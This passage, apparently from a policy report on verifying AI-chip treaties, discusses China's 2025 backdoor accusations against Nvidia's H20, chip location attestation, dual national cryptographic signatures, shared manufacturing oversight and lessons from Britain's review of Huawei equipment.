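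The same could happen to a treaty device if an outside state, or a party that had lost interest in the treaty, controlled something essential to making the chip, such as the design software, a factory or the machines inside it. Inspectors who had spent years getting to know one chip would then have to start again with a replacement. The two parties could stockpile spares, as Huawei offered to do for two British phone companies to cover five years of expected needs. They could also choose an older manufacturing process that both can run without foreign help, which would also make the chip easier to photograph.

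### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI accelerator that the company sold in China. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking functions, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, reported that the regulator had told Nvidia to explain itself and submit proof. Fortune (2025) reported that a company spokesperson denied that Nvidia's chips contained any backdoor for remote access or control.

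heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* traces the first claim to a bill that members of both American parties introduced in May 2025. The regulator's second claim is weaker than it sounds. That Nvidia could build such functions does not show that it had put them in the H20, and the statement describes no circuit, firmware or test. If anything, a bill that would require tracking suggests that its sponsors thought existing chips lacked it.

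Nvidia's denial is equally hard to check, because describing a closed chip's functions cannot prove that it has no hidden ones. Nvidia would have had to disclose the design and let inspectors compare it with chips chosen at random. Even then, a later firmware update could add a hidden function.

The dispute is awkward for AI verification because a tracking function and a verification function can use the same parts. A server at a known place could check a chip's location by timing its attestation. The server would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign the number and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip holding the key is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the chip also needed an expiring licence, as in the flexHEG design, whoever issued the licences could shut it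 down remotely.

A treaty would therefore require China to accept functions much like those its regulator called a security risk. The regulator objected to functions that a foreign company or government might control in secret. A treaty could limit the device to answering agreed questions over a connection that the Prover can watch, and could give both sides the same access to each other's chips. The United States and China could discuss such terms in the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026.

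### Choosing algorithms, a maker and key holders

China has also reduced its reliance on foreign security chips. Its counterpart to the Trusted Platform Module, the Trusted Cryptography Module, uses the Chinese national algorithms SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption.

Distrust of another country's algorithms has some basis. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG report, cites speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American standards, the encryption method DES and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. An American government would have the same reason to worry about SM2.

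The chip could put two signatures on each report, an American-approved one and a Chinese one, much as Caliptra's certificates already carry two kinds. This would require extra circuits and give inspectors more to audit. A second signature would not help if both private keys came from the same rigged random number generator, as Dual_EC_DRBG is suspected of being, so the chip would still have to mix in random numbers from each state.

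Aarne and Petrie suggest that a device could contain two processors, each built by a different bloc to the same specification, and lock if their outputs differed. Signatures made with different algorithms would never match, so the device would have to compare the reports before signing. Each processor could then sign with its own bloc's algorithm. Both blocs would still have to trust the casing around the part that makes the comparison. Aarne and Petrie propose several casings, one inside the other, each from a different bloc. They also suggest that each bloc could design the casings that protect the other's AI chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. They reject the same arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could leave itself a way to restrict the other's chips.

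If one factory made the chips for everyone, Aarne and Petrie propose stationing a representative of each bloc there and having someone other than the manufacturer test every chip. They would also send chips to testing facilities at random and examine about one finished device in a thousand in detail. If 1,000 altered devices got through, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

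The Huawei centre's experience suggests that no single party should control the firmware keys. The centre's staff could read the code and the NCSC could demand repairs, but a phone company could still install software that the inspectors had been unable to evaluate, and one company did. Under the multi-party approval that Petrie and Aarne propose, each state could rebuild the firmware from its source code and sign the update only if the hashes matched. If they differed, the update could not be installed.

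### Whether a published design would have helped

A public design would have solved some of Britain's problems with Huawei. Experts in other countries could have shared the work of reviewing it, and anyone could have noticed missing source code. But a public design would not have lifted the sanctions or changed Chinese law. Huawei lost its place in British 5G even though it offered more access than most suppliers do.

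But this is weak evidence against open hardware. Huawei showed its code only to a few dozen vetted people, and its products were much larger and changed much more often than a small security chip would. Britain could also buy 5G equipment from Ericsson and Nokia. For fibre broadband, where Nokia was the only established alternative, the NCSC preferred to keep Huawei for a transitional period and accept the risk. A treaty Verifier would usually face a similar choice, between an imperfect device and none, and might tolerate flaws that a customer with other suppliers would not.

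The H20 dispute is even weaker evidence. Nvidia's chip was closed, so the dispute cannot show how Beijing would respond to an open one. The accusation was also prompted by an American bill, not by anything Chinese engineers had publicly shown to be in the chip, so the regulator might have summoned Nvidia even if the design had been public. The regulator may also have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chip makers.

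Aarne and Petrie expect that a detailed international review, in which the designers justify each choice, could probably settle most fears about an existing open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. They also accept that a sufficiently suspicious state might insist on a new design that its own engineers help create. The Huawei case gives some support to that caution, because outside pressure for changes worked slowly. British officials had pressed the company since 2010 to improve how it built its software, but according to the 2021 report, the quality was still below what the NCSC expected.
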